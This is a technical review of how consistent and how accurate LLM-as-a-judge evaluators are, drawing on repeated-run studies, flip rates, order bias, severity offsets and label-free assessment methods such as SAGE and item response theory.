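The same noise is a serious problem for a shop that uses the scores to block individual replies. If a reply's long-run average is a quarter of a point above the pass mark and the noise is normally distributed, the reply fails on about 31% of runs. The same judge could therefore produce a dependable dashboard but pass one reply and block an identical one.

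Comparing two chatbots is an intermediate case. If both answer the same 400 messages, the difficulty of the messages largely cancels out. Run noise then makes up a larger share of the remaining variation, so extra runs help more than they do when evaluating a single chatbot. If the real difference between the chatbots has a standard deviation of 0.3 across messages, the standard error of the average difference is 0.038 with run noise and 0.015 without it.

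None of these standard errors includes the offset. If the judge scores 0.2 points too low, the estimated average stays 0.2 too low with 400 replies or 40,000. *CyclicJudge* (2026) gives the variance of a benchmark average over $n$ scenarios, $m$ generated answers per scenario and $K$ judges out of a pool of $K_{\text{tot}}$:

$$\frac{\sigma^2_\alpha}{n} + \frac{\sigma^2_\beta}{nm} + \frac{\sigma^2_\varepsilon}{nmK} + \frac{\sigma^2_\gamma}{K}\cdot\frac{K_{\text{tot}}-K}{K_{\text{tot}}-1}.$$

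The first three terms are noise from scenarios, answers and individual verdicts, and they shrink as the benchmark grows. The last comes from differences between the judges' offsets and contains neither $n$ nor $m$. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) also concludes that collecting more items cannot reduce disagreement between judges. The last term falls to zero when a team uses every judge in the pool, but this only cancels the judges' deviations from the pool's average. If all the judges are too lenient, the average is too lenient as well.

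### Conflict and mere independence

Consistency and accuracy conflict only when the same change to a judge improves one and worsens the other. Many changes affect only one of them. For example, lowering a severe judge's pass mark makes its decisions more accurate without changing the flip rate of its scores. Finding some judges that are accurate but inconsistent, and others that are consistent but inaccurate, shows only that the two goals are independent.

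In terms of mean squared error, suppose a new prompt lowers the run-noise variance by $\Delta_e$ and raises the repeatable part, $b^2 + \sigma^2_d$, by $\Delta_b$. The judge has become more consistent, and it has become less accurate if

$$\Delta_b > \frac{\Delta_e}{k}.$$

Whether a more consistent judge is also more accurate therefore sometimes depends on the number of runs averaged. Suppose an engineer rewrites the prompt of the judge that scores 2 points too low with run noise of 6, so that it always scores exactly 5 points too low. The mean squared error falls from 40 to 25 on single runs, but rises from 22 to 25 for averages of two runs and from 8 to 25 for averages of nine. A team should therefore accept the new prompt if it stores single scores and keep the old one if it already averages. If either team has enough labels to measure the new offset, it should use the new prompt and add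 5 points to every score, which brings the error to zero.

Buvanesh and colleagues found a trade-off between variance and bias when they changed how many solutions the judge scored in one call. Larger groups need fewer calls, so each solution can be scored more times for the same money, which lowers the variance. On programming problems, however, groups of eight had a higher bias than smaller groups, possibly because comparing so many programs at once is harder.

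Some trade-offs that look similar are between two kinds of accuracy and don't involve consistency. Lyu and Thompson changed a fine-tuned judge from scoring responses one at a time to scoring them together, with examples. The judge then ordered responses better, but its average scores for tasks and occupations agreed less well with the workers'.

The rule for ties can also determine whether a conflict exists. Feng and colleagues analyse a judge that votes four times on a pair, twice with each order of the candidates, and picks the right one 60% of the time on average. If order has no effect, the majority is right 47.5% of the time, wrong 17.9% and tied 34.6%. If the judge is instead always right in one order and right 20% of the time in the other, its average is still 60%, but the vote counts vary less from one set of four to the next because two of the votes are fixed. The majority is then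 right 36% of the time, never wrong, and tied 64% of the time. If ties earn no credit, consistency has risen and accuracy has fallen. If ties are settled with a coin flip, accuracy rises from 64.8% to 68%.

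## How often a judge changes its own verdict

Making a judge more consistent only helps if its verdicts vary a lot from run to run. Researchers measure this run noise by giving the judge the same input several times and counting how often the verdict changes. The results range from never to more than a quarter of the time.

### Early measurements

Yagubyan names *Large language models are inconsistent and biased evaluators* (Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara, 2024) as the closest predecessor to the 50-run experiment described below. In December 2024, Schroeder and Wood-Doughty published *Can You Trust LLM Judgments?*, a study based entirely on repeated judgments. Three small open models picked the best of five answers to each of 55 benchmark questions, and each model made every choice 100 times with only the random seed changing.

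They summarized the results with McDonald's omega, a reliability coefficient from psychology. When errors are independent between runs, it is

$$\omega = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2 + \sum_i \theta_{ii}},$$

where $\lambda_i$ measures how closely run $i$ follows what all the runs have in common and $\theta_{ii}$ is the variance of that run's error. At temperatures from 0.25 to 1, omega lay between 0.42 and 0.80. At temperature 0 it was exactly 1 for every judge. Schroeder and Wood-Doughty call this "fixed randomness" and warn against taking it as reassurance, since a judge that repeats one output 100 times has still given only one opinion.

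The omega values are hard to interpret. Omega describes the sum of all 100 runs, and if the runs are equally good, an omega of 0.70 means that two single runs correlate at only about 0.02. Omega also requires numbers, but the answers' labels, A to E, have no order. The differences between tasks are a little more informative. Omega was about 0.99 when the same judges only marked answers correct or incorrect, with the right answer in the prompt. This task was easy, since they marked only about 4% of the answers correct.

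At every temperature above 0, omega was lower on SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test, than on BBH, a harder reasoning test. Schroeder and Wood-Doughty attribute this to the five SQuAD answers usually all being correct, which gave the judge little basis for choosing one. That is plausible, but all five answers to the typical BBH question were wrong, so there was no obvious best answer there either.

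### Three runs on three tasks

In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) ran three larger open models three times each on three tasks and used Krippendorff's alpha to measure how closely each model's runs agreed.

| Judge | Is the summary consistent with its source? | Which of two conversations is better? |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen | 0.63 | 0.51 |
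| Qwen3-32B | 0.79 | 0.56 |

Qwen3-32B, the most consistent judge, gave the same verdict in all three runs on only 61.3% of the conversations taken from MT-Bench. In early trials, increasing the number of runs to ten did not significantly change the results.

In the third task, the judges rated summaries from 1 to 5 on coherence, factual consistency, fluency and relevance. DeepSeek and Qwen agreed well with themselves on coherence and factual consistency but very poorly on fluency. Haldar and Hockenmaier conclude that a judge's reliability depends heavily on which quality it is rating. But part of the difference may come from alpha, which can be low simply because the items hardly differ, as they would if nearly all the summaries were fluent. A flip rate for each quality would help separate the two explanations.

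### Fifty runs on closely matched answers

Yagubyan chose a hard case, with 29 questions that each had two good answers, one from GPT-4o-mini and one from GPT-4o. The two sets of answers averaged 9.3 and 9.4 on a 10-point scale. Two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, then compared each pair 50 times at temperature 1.

The mean flip rate was 13.6%, but few pairs were close to it. The medians were 4% and 6%, and about a third of the pairs never flipped. Each judge had a flip rate above 20% on eight of the 29 questions (28%). The highest was 56%, on a reasoning question where GPT-4.1-mini's most common verdict was a tie. Flips were most common in coding, writing and reasoning, but with two to four questions per category, the differences between categories weren't statistically significant. Comparing a good chatbot with a bad one should produce fewer flips than this, while comparing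 two versions of the same chatbot might produce about as many.

Some of these flips may be order effects, since Yagubyan randomized the order of the answers. A judge that always picked the first answer would have a flip rate of about 50%. In a rerun at temperature 0, with ten trials per pair, flip rates fell to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. Yagubyan attributes the remaining flips to the provider's servers, but if the rerun also randomized the order, they include order effects too. Few flips remained for GPT-4o-mini, so sampling probably caused most of its flips at temperature 1. This is less clear for GPT-4.1-mini, because its flip rate on one pair was still 50%, about what order alone could produce.

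The paper also reports that "A" won the majority of trials on 21 of 29 questions with GPT-4o-mini, and treats this as a bias toward the first answer. But "A" sometimes means the answer shown first and sometimes the answer that GPT-4o-mini wrote. The result could therefore reflect the judge's preference for its own writing, as Yagubyan acknowledges.

Both judges also scored each answer separately 50 times. The two answers' average scores differed by only 0.19 points for GPT-4o-mini and 0.36 for GPT-4.1-mini, while a single score typically varied by about 0.6 points from run to run. Yet when comparing the two answers directly, the judges often picked the same one in a large majority of runs. Yagubyan calls this the pairwise–pointwise gap and concludes that forcing a choice can make a negligible difference look like a clear preference.

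The judges' consistent preferences could also reflect real differences between the answers. When most answers score a 9 or a 10, the scale has little room to record such differences, but a direct comparison might still detect them. The significance test doesn't rule this out, because it tested whether one model's answers scored higher across all the questions, and opposite preferences on different questions would cancel out. Human labels could show whether the consistent preferences were right, but the experiment had none.

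### A stable total with unstable verdicts

*Behind Aggregate Scores* (Yorke, 2026) provides the clearest recent measurement. GPT-4.1 compared two models' answers to 500 difficult coding and mathematics prompts from the Arena-Hard benchmark. Yorke used a fixed model version at temperature 0, showed the judge each pair in both orders, and averaged the two verdicts, so order effects could not be mistaken for variation between runs.

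Three runs with the standard judge prompt gave total scores of 52.8, 54.0 and 53.5 out of 100. On average, 21.2% of the prompts changed outcome between two runs, moving between a win, a tie and a loss. The total hardly moved because the changes nearly cancelled out. Of the 105 prompts that changed between the first two runs, 56 moved toward one model and 49 toward the other. Even so, a change of about a point moved the tested model from 11th to 7th and back to 11th in a ranking of 28, where several neighbors were less than two points away.

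The verdict changes were concentrated in close calls. Yorke used one run to measure how strongly the judge preferred one answer over the other, on a scale from 0 to 2, and the other two runs to count changes.

| Strength of preference | Prompts that changed outcome |
|---|---|
| 0 (tie) | 43.4% |
| 0.5 | 33.8% |
| 1 | 17.6% |
| 1.5 | 4.3% |
| 2 | 5.5% |

Some verdicts change because a small shift in score can turn a near-tie into a win, but the scoring rule explains few of the changes. When Yorke counted preferences of half a point as ties, the share of changed outcomes fell only from 21.2% to 19.3%.

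### Judges that hardly changed

Other studies found almost no variation. In *DAFE*, Badshah and Sajjad (2025) gave GPT-3.5-turbo 100 answers to factual questions, along with human-written reference answers, and asked it to judge each answer true or false and explain why. Over five runs at temperature 0, no verdict changed, although the explanations often cited different facts. Because the sample was only 100 answers, the true share of unstable answers could still be as high as about 3%.

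A judge's scores on a graded scale can be stable too. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, a study of how fine-tuning can make models behave harmfully, used Claude Haiku 4.5 to rate how well aligned short texts were, from 0 to 10. In three runs at temperature 0 on 100 texts, 94% of the texts got the same score every time, and the intraclass correlation was 0.977. At temperature 0.3, scores moved by an average of only 0.21 points. A wide spread of scores raises the intraclass correlation, and the researchers had chosen roughly equal numbers of low-, middle- and high-scoring texts. Yagubyan's answers nearly all deserved high scores, and their intraclass correlations were 0.58 and 0.77. The 94% figure doesn't depend on the spread in this way, so it is better evidence that Haiku was consistent.

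*MÖVE* (Dalerci, Michael and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, reports a test in which GPT-4o mini scored 200 outputs per task ten times at temperature 0. The mean scores were similarly stable, with 95% intervals only 0.009 to 0.021 wide on a scale from 0 to 1. Scores for single outputs varied more. Their standard deviation between runs was about 0.05, which implies a range of roughly 0.2 for 95% of an output's scores. That range is a large part of the gap between the best and worst of the benchmark's 39 models, whose average summarization scores ran from 0.46 to 0.78. The judge's scores were therefore stable enough for comparing averages but too variable to show whether a particular summary deserved a 0.6 or a 0.7.

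All of these judges run on models released in 2025 or earlier. Some newer models can't be run at a low temperature. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared three recent models as judges, and GPT-5.6 Luna had to run at a temperature of 1, while the other two ran at 0.

### Why the results differ

The studies use different statistics, but most can be converted into the chance that two runs disagree about an item. For example, if three runs are not unanimous, at least two of the three pairs of runs disagree. Qwen3-32B's three runs were not unanimous on 38.7% of conversations, so the chance that two of its runs disagree about a conversation is at least 26%.

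| Study | Judge and task | Temperature | Two runs disagree on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haldar and Hockenmaier | Qwen3-32B, two conversations | Above 0 | At least 26% |
| Yorke | GPT-4.1, two answers, reasoning first | 0 | 18% to 21% |
| Yagubyan | GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, two closely matched answers, label only | 1 | At least 18% |
| Yorke | GPT-4.1, two answers, label only | 0 | 2% to 7% |
| Schreiber and Goldstein | Claude Haiku 4.5, score from 0 to 10 | 0 | 4% to 6% |
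| Badshah and Sajjad | GPT-3.5-turbo, true or false with a reference answer and an explanation | 0 | 0% |

Closeness is the best-supported explanation because its effect appears within single studies, where the judge and the prompt stay the same. In Yorke's data, ties changed about eight times as often as strong preferences. Yagubyan's pairs show a similar split, with 14 averaging a flip rate of 2.9% and the other 15 averaging 23.6%, although some contrast was inevitable because Yagubyan sorted the pairs by flip rate. A benchmark's average flip rate therefore depends heavily on how many close calls it contains.

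The number of possible verdicts seems to matter less than one might expect. Llama-3.1-70B had an alpha of only 0.33 on a yes-or-no question about summaries, while Haiku was very stable with eleven possible scores. A binary verdict is stable if the answer being judged clearly passes or fails, and a reference answer often makes this clear. In Badshah and Sajjad's test, the judge mostly had to check whether two short answers meant the same thing.

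Lowering the temperature makes a judge more consistent, but less than the usual advice suggests. Going from 1 to 0 removed 79% of GPT-4o-mini's flips and 43% of GPT-4.1-mini's. At temperature 0, GPT-4.1 still changed about a fifth of its outcomes when it reasoned first. Output length may explain this, since longer outputs are less repeatable. The standard Arena-Hard prompt has the judge write its own answer before comparing the other two. With label-only prompts, the same model changed 2% to 7% of its outcomes, but those prompts also dropped other instructions, so Yorke's experiment doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning. Shorter outputs also don't necessarily make a judge more consistent. GPT-3.5-turbo became less consistent when Badshah and Sajjad stopped asking it for explanations, changing 13% of its verdicts between runs.

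Consistency also depends on the model. On the same summaries and prompt, alpha ranged from 0.33 to 0.79 across models. Newer models aren't reliably more consistent, since GPT-4.1-mini changed its verdict slightly more often than the older GPT-4o-mini.

### Stable verdicts without labels

Yagubyan multiplies the mean flip rate by the number of questions and concludes that a 100-question benchmark contains about 14 incorrect outcomes per run. That would be true only if the most common verdict were always right. If a judge prefers the worse of two replies in 80% of runs, it is right only in the other 20%, which are counted as flips. Identifying such cases requires labels showing which reply is better.

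Comparing a judge with a second one can show that something is wrong, but not which judge is wrong. Haiku's scores barely moved between runs, but they differed from GPT-4.1-mini's by an average of 2.27 points out of 10 on the same texts. In *MÖVE*, the differences between judges were two to four times as large as those between one judge's runs. Dalerci and colleagues looked into why and found that GPT-4o mini marked an answer as unfaithful to its source unless the source stated the causal link explicitly, while Llama 3.3 70B also accepted reasonable inferences. A judge can apply either rule consistently, so rerunning the judges can't show which rule is accurate. That depends on what the benchmark's users mean by "faithful".

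A judge can also be stable because it misses relevant differences between texts. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) made some edits that left the quality being judged intact, so the verdict should have stayed the same, and others that changed it, so the verdict should have changed too. Human annotators confirmed the direction of the changes. Across seven judges, the score for keeping the verdict under the first kind of edit was 0.945, but the score for responding to the second kind was only 0.319. The judges tended to notice when a claim had been broadened but mostly missed when it had been stated with stronger commitment. The experiment varied the text and did not repeat identical inputs, but a judge that overlooks such a change will look very consistent in a rerun.

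Agreement among several judges is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems. Rao and Callison-Burch compared language-model judges with Jev, a classifier that returns probabilities, not text. On Jev's most confident errors, 96% of the language models' verdicts gave the same wrong answer, compared with the 50% expected if their errors were independent.

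## Studies that measure both goals in the same judges

To find out whether consistent judges are also accurate, researchers have to run the same judges repeatedly and compare their verdicts with labels. Two large studies from 2026 did this, and in both, a judge's consistency over repeated runs predicted its accuracy poorly. For pairwise judges, order consistency predicted accuracy much better.

### Twenty-one judges on three benchmarks

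Norman and colleagues tested models from nine providers in March and April 2026 and collected about 541,000 judgments. They used one judge prompt and a temperature of 0 throughout. The labels came from MT-Bench (2,391 comparisons with human preferences), JudgeBench (350 pairs in which one answer is objectively correct) and RewardBench (2,981 pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer). On the first two benchmarks, they also ran 17 of the judges (the number in the paper's appendix; its text gives 16) three to five times per pair, with the answers in both orders.

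Repeated runs rarely disagreed. The average flip rate was about 3% on MT-Bench and 5% on JudgeBench, lower than in most of the pairwise tests in the previous section. Using a low temperature and turning off built-in reasoning in most of the judges probably helped.

JudgeBench is the better test of accuracy because its answers are verified. Krippendorff's alpha over repeated runs measures test-retest reliability. Five of the judges illustrate the many possible combinations of accuracy and reliability on JudgeBench.

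| Judge | Test-retest reliability | Verdicts that change with the order | Kappa with the correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.978 | 2.0% | 0.841 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.974 | 2.2% | 0.875 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.979 | 36.7% | 0.289 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 0.878 | 15.6% | 0.715 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.868 | 19.6% | 0.372 |

Qwen 3 8B, a small open model, is the paper's main example of a judge that is consistent but wrong. On MT-Bench its test-retest reliability was 0.992, the highest of all, and its position bias was 0.192, meaning that the first answer's win rate was 19 points away from 50%. On JudgeBench it was again the most consistent judge, by a hair, and had the third-lowest kappa of the 21. MiniMax M2.7 was the reverse, with one of the lower test-retest scores and the fifth-highest kappa. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 did well on everything. (Gemini had a small allowance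 of 128 tokens for built-in reasoning, which most of the others did not, so the comparison isn't quite even.)

Norman and colleagues don't calculate how closely the two goals go together, but the figures in their appendix are enough to do so. Across the 17 judges, the correlations with kappa are:

| Measure of consistency | MT-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Test-retest reliability | 0.19 | 0.32 |
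| Share of verdicts that change with the order | −0.74 | −0.89 |

With so few judges, a correlation of 0.32 is hard to distinguish from zero, since its 95% interval runs from about −0.19 to 0.69. It also depends on which judges are included. Removing Qwen 3 8B raises it to 0.60, but also removing Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 lowers it to 0.35. More consistent judges may be slightly more accurate, but this correlation is too uncertain to justify choosing a judge for its consistency.

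The order of the answers is so much more informative partly for a mechanical reason. When a pair has one correct answer, a judge whose verdict changes with the order must be wrong in at least one of the two orders. If a share $f$ of its verdicts change, its accuracy averaged over both orders can be at most

$$1 - \frac{f}{2}.$$

For Qwen 3 8B this cap is 82%. The judge picked the correct answer only 64.5% of the time, so the cap explains only part of its inaccuracy. Presumably a judge that can't identify the correct answer is also more easily swayed by position. The same arithmetic applies to repeated runs, but with flip rates around 5% the cap is too high to matter.

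Results on one benchmark were also a poor guide to results on another. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth by kappa on MT-Bench but 20th on JudgeBench, and its share of order-dependent verdicts rose from 8% to 25%. Its test-retest reliability fell only from 0.954 to 0.892, so reruns would have given little warning to a team that tested this judge on everyday preferences and then used it to check mathematics. Position bias also differed widely between models from the same provider. It was 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.125 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Answer length had almost no correlation with any judge's verdicts on MT-Bench, though Norman and colleagues warn that another prompt might give a different result.

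### How much of the kappa gap comes from chance

How accurate these judges look depends heavily on the measure. Norman and colleagues found that kappa was lower than raw agreement for every judge on every benchmark, and they attribute this "kappa deflation" to chance agreement. On MT-Bench, where the gap averaged 38.6 points, ties probably explain at least as much of it as chance agreement does. Readers can check this against the results for all three benchmarks.

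Rearranging the formula for kappa gives the gap that chance alone should produce when raw agreement is $p_o$ and chance agreement is $p_e$:

$$p_o - \kappa = (1 - p_o)\,\frac{p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

The gap is by far the largest on MT-Bench, although for judges with the same raw agreement it should be smaller there than on the other two benchmarks, because MT-Bench has three labels instead of two. With two equally common labels, $p_e$ is one half and the gap equals the rate of disagreement, while with three, $p_e$ is one third and the gap is only half that rate.

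| Benchmark | Labels | Average raw agreement | Gap expected from chance | Reported gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | First, second, tie | 83% | 8 points | 39 points |
| JudgeBench | First, second | 79% | 21 points | 24 points |
| RewardBench | First, second | 91% | 9 points | 10 points |

On the two benchmarks without ties, chance agreement explains nearly the whole gap between raw agreement and kappa. On MT-Bench, the rest of the gap probably comes from ties, which only the kappa seems to include. With a chance agreement of one third, Gemini 3.1 Pro's raw agreement of 0.849 would give a kappa of 0.77, but the reported kappa is 0.511, which corresponds to a raw agreement of 0.674. Ties could quite plausibly explain the lower figure, since agreement would fall from 0.849 to about 0.67 if humans called 21% of the pairs ties and the judge never matched them.

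On this reading, ties account for 17.5 of the 33.8 points and chance for the other 16.3. Correcting for chance before adding the ties would attribute more to the ties, about 26 points. Either way, at least half of Gemini's gap comes from comparing two measures on different sets of pairs.

A judge's kappa on MT-Bench therefore depends partly on how readily it calls a tie. All 21 judges score between 0.376 and 0.511 on MT-Bench, compared with 0.271 to 0.875 on JudgeBench. MT-Bench is poorly suited to testing for a link between consistency and accuracy because the differences between judges are small and partly reflect how they handle ties.

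### Twelve judges of student essays

For scores on a scale, the best evidence comes from the essay audit by Sunkavalli, who fixed the hypotheses and decision rules before collecting any data. Twelve judges each scored 977 Brazilian practice essays three times, awarding up to 200 points for each of five skills. The temperature was 0.7, and a limit of 100 tokens left no room for written reasoning. Eleven of the judges also scored 1,400 English essays from four sets, each essay with scores from two trained human raters. (The provider had withdrawn the twelfth in the meantime.)

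The judges were consistent across runs. Nine reached a dependability of 0.80 with a single run, and the other three needed two. But this coefficient counts only run noise as error, and run noise was a small part of the variation in the Brazilian scores.

| Source of variation | Variance | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Essay topics | 836 | 3.5% |
| Essays on the same topic | 13,716 | 56.7% |
| Severity of the judges | 4,048 | 16.7% |
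| Judges differing by topic | 245 | 1.0% |
| Judges differing by essay | 3,471 | 14.3% |
| Run noise | 1,877 | 7.8% |

The three rows for differences between judges add up to 32%, four times the run noise, and these differences recur on every run. If a school picked one of these judges at random and ran it once, about 60% of the variance in the scores would come from the essays and their topics. Averaging unlimited runs of that judge would raise this share only to 65%, while averaging one run from each of the 12 judges would raise it to 95%. The 95% does not measure agreement with human scores, because an error shared by all the judges would be counted as a real difference between essays.

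The average judge's scores varied so little between runs that scores from a single run could correlate with perfect labels at up to 0.94. The actual correlations with the human scores were about 0.5, so inconsistency explains very little of the shortfall. Some of the shortfall comes from the labels, which practice websites produced by undocumented methods. On the English essays, the best judge in each set correlated with one trained rater at 0.51 to 0.69, while the two trained raters correlated with each other at 0.62 to 0.77.

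Severity varied far more among the model judges than among trained human raters. On average, Llama 3.3 70B scored the Brazilian essays 30 points too high and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored them 189 points too low, hence the 219-point range mentioned earlier. In the English sets, the two human raters' averages differed by at most 1% of the scale, while the judges' averages spread over 15% to 33% of it. Eleven averages tend to spread further than two, but after adjusting for this, severity still varied 8 to 15 times as much among the judges.

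Whether the more consistent essay judges were also more accurate depends on how accuracy is defined. The typical error in the table is the root mean square difference from the human score. The last column removes each judge's offset by subtracting the squared offset from the squared typical error.

| Judge | Runs needed for a dependability of 0.80 | Average offset | Correlation with humans | Typical error | Typical error without the offset |
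|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nova 2 Lite | 2 | −23 | 0.50 | 165 | 163 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1 | +30 | 0.50 | 183 | 181 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | −147 | 0.56 | 216 | 158 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1 | −189 | 0.53 | 243 | 153 |

Nova 2 Lite, an inexpensive Amazon model, was among the three least consistent judges but tied for the smallest typical error. Claude Sonnet 4.6 needed only one run but had the largest typical error. Removing the offsets changes the order completely and gives Sonnet the smallest error of all 12 judges. A school with a fixed pass mark and no labelled essays should therefore avoid Sonnet, but one that can measure the offset might well prefer it.

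However, subtracting one number isn't always enough. On the Brazilian essays, the judges scored the weakest fifth 62 points above the human scores and the strongest fifth 216 points below. Sorting essays by an unreliable human score always produces some of this pattern, so Sunkavalli repeated the analysis on the English essays, sorting them by one rater's score and measuring the judges' errors against the other's. The pattern held in two of the four sets, disappeared in one and reversed in the last. The section on deployed pipelines discusses how far labelled essays can correct such errors.

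The audit also tested whether judges were as accurate as a second trained rater. Each English set has its own scale, so the comparison is meaningful only within a row.

| Essay set | Typical error of the best judge | Typical difference between the two human raters |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.85 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| 7 | 3.54 | 1.88 |
| 8 | 2.63 | 2.74 |

Even the best judge fell short on three of the four sets. The plan had not specified how many sets a judge had to succeed on, and Sunkavalli took the strict view that one was not enough.

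The temperature experiment is perhaps the most useful one for anyone who wants to change a judge's settings. The temperature of 0.7 caused between 38% and 100% of the run noise, depending on the judge. At temperature 0, one judge became fully repeatable, but no judge's average score moved by more than 9 points out of 1,000. Lowering the temperature therefore made the judges more consistent but barely changed their severity, which was the part of their error that mattered most.

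### Assessing judges without labels

Some researchers think consistency can serve as a proxy for accuracy. Labels are expensive, people disagree about them, and a judge that contradicts itself must be wrong somewhere. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces SAGE, a test suite based on this idea. It has 650 questions with six answers each. The judge compares all 15 pairs of answers in both orders, giving 30 verdicts per question.

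SAGE measures how often a judge's verdict on a pair of answers changes when their order is swapped. It also measures the smallest number of verdicts, out of 30, that would have to change for all of them to fit a single ranking (with ties allowed). The easy version of the test uses answers from six models of very different ability, while the hard version uses only answers from Gemini 2.5 Flash, which are much closer in quality. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most consistent of 13 judges. Swapping the order changed its verdicts on 7% of the easy pairs and 25% of the hard ones, compared with 22% and 57% for Llama 3.1 8B.

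These scores track accuracy closely. Across the 13 models, the first score had a rank correlation of 0.80 with error rates on LLMBar, a benchmark with human labels, and 0.89 with error rates on questions from RewardBench 2. For the second score, the correlations were 0.79 and 0.88. The LLMBar pairs were deliberately difficult, with a wrong answer that looked good on the surface.

This is compatible with the weak relationship between test-retest reliability and accuracy in Norman and colleagues' data, because SAGE doesn't rerun identical inputs. Its first score measures order consistency, along with some random variation between runs, since the judges ran at their default temperatures. The second measures mostly the same thing, because every pair whose verdict changes with the order needs at least one correction. Gemini 2.5 Pro's verdict changed on 25% of hard pairs, which accounts for at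 least 3.75 of the 4.08 corrections it needed per question. Circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, added very little. Both studies therefore support the conclusion that models with higher order consistency tend to be more accurate.

Feng, Wang and colleagues also argue that if the correct verdicts form a consistent ranking, a judge must have made at least as many errors as the number of corrections needed to make its verdicts consistent. By this argument, Gemini 2.5 Pro was wrong on at least 13.6% of the hard verdicts (4.08 out of 30) and Llama 3.1 8B on at least 29.6%. The argument is sound and gives useful figures without any labels, but they are only minimums. A judge that always prefers the longer answer never contradicts itself, so it would get perfect scores on both SAGE measures no matter how often the shorter answer was better.

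The correlations have weaknesses too. The RewardBench 2 comparison used 599 of SAGE's own questions, so the question set wasn't independent. The 13 models ranged from Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3.1 8B to Gemini 2.5 Pro, and more capable models are likely to do better on any test. Judges of similar ability are harder to separate. Qwen3-4B, a very small model, ranks ahead of GPT-5-Chat on both versions of SAGE. It may be the better judge, but labels are needed to check.

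Human labels also have problems. When 20 graduate students compared answers to a sample of 50 questions, the verdicts for the two orders didn't match on 14.5% of the easy pairs and 33.2% of the hard ones. Different students judged the two orders, so these figures measure disagreement between people rather than one person's inconsistency. They still show that a single person's label on a close call is weak evidence of which answer is better. Human labels are also expensive. A full SAGE run costs less than \$7, while the researchers estimate that having people make the same comparisons would cost about \$82,000. This makes SAGE attractive for a first selection among many models.

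### Consistency as an entry requirement

A more cautious approach is to test judges for consistency first and check accuracy only for those that pass. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2026) works this out in detail, using a family of statistical models from educational testing that separate a student's ability from the difficulty of the questions. Here the outputs take the place of the students, and the prompts that of the questions.

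Each judge scored the same outputs with four versions of its prompt: the original, one with typing errors, one with extra line breaks and one with a few synonyms. The model assumes that the probability of output $j$ getting a score of at least $k$ with prompt version $p$ is

$$P(Y_{pj} \ge k) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_p(\theta_j - \beta_{pk})}}.$$

Here $\theta_j$ is the output's quality as this judge perceives it, which is the same for all four prompt versions. The other two terms depend on the version. $\alpha_p$ is how sharply the scores respond to quality, and $\beta_{pk}$ is the quality at which the output has a 50% chance of scoring $k$ or more.

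The test requires a judge to meet two conditions. The first is consistency across prompt wordings. Outputs that get the same score should be about equally similar in estimated quality whichever version of the prompt the judge used, and the measure of this may vary by no more than 10% between versions. The second is a marginal reliability of at least 0.70, which means that at least 70% of the variance in estimated quality comes from differences between outputs and the rest from uncertainty in the estimates. Seven judges were tested on 20 criteria for summaries, conversations, helpful answers and generated images. None met both conditions on every criterion, and none met both on any of the image criteria.

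The image results are the best argument for testing wording consistency as well as reliability. The judges' marginal reliability was high, between 0.80 and 0.96, but their correlations with human scores ranged only from −0.25 to 0.22. A team that checked only reliability would have approved these judges, which failed the wording condition.

Choi and colleagues also distinguish this failure from a difference in scale. On summaries, the quality the judges perceived rose steadily with the human score, though at a different rate, which rescaling could correct. On images, perceived quality often levelled off or fell as the human score rose, which suggests that the judges were assessing something else.

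But the entry requirement can also reject good judges. Although the procedure calls for checking accuracy only after a judge has passed, Choi and colleagues report human correlations for all of them, so one can see which judges it would have turned away. These are the results for whether a summary is factually consistent with its source:

| Judge | Variation between prompt versions | Marginal reliability | Passes? | Correlation with humans |
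|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7% | 0.55 | No | 0.75 |
| Qwen3-235B | 8% | 0.66 | No | 0.73 |
| Qwen3-30B | 15% | 0.60 | No | 0.72 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 7% | 0.78 | Yes | 0.67 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 25% | 0.63 | No | 0.65 |
| GPT-4o | 5% | 0.91 | Yes | 0.61 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 92% | 0.88 | No | 0.55 |

The three judges that agreed best with people all failed, while GPT-4o passed with the second-lowest correlation. Most of the failures were due to the reliability threshold. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B were well within the limit for wording. Like the other reliability coefficients, marginal reliability falls when the outputs are similar in quality. If most of the summaries were factually correct, an accurate judge would give nearly all of them the top score and have low reliability, while a judge whose scores reflected nonexistent differences could have high reliability.

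A consistency requirement is still reasonable if a team states it in terms of decisions, such as the share of replies that switch between pass and fail when someone fixes a typo in the prompt.

### Judges that agree with people more than people agree with each other

In *Judge's Verdict*, Han, Titericz and colleagues (2025) had 54 models and three trained annotators compare 1,994 answers with reference answers and give no credit, partial credit or full credit. The paper calls some of the models "super-consistent" because they agree with the annotators clearly more than the annotators agree with one another. In the terms used here, this concerns accuracy. The study did not report how stable the verdicts were over repeated runs.

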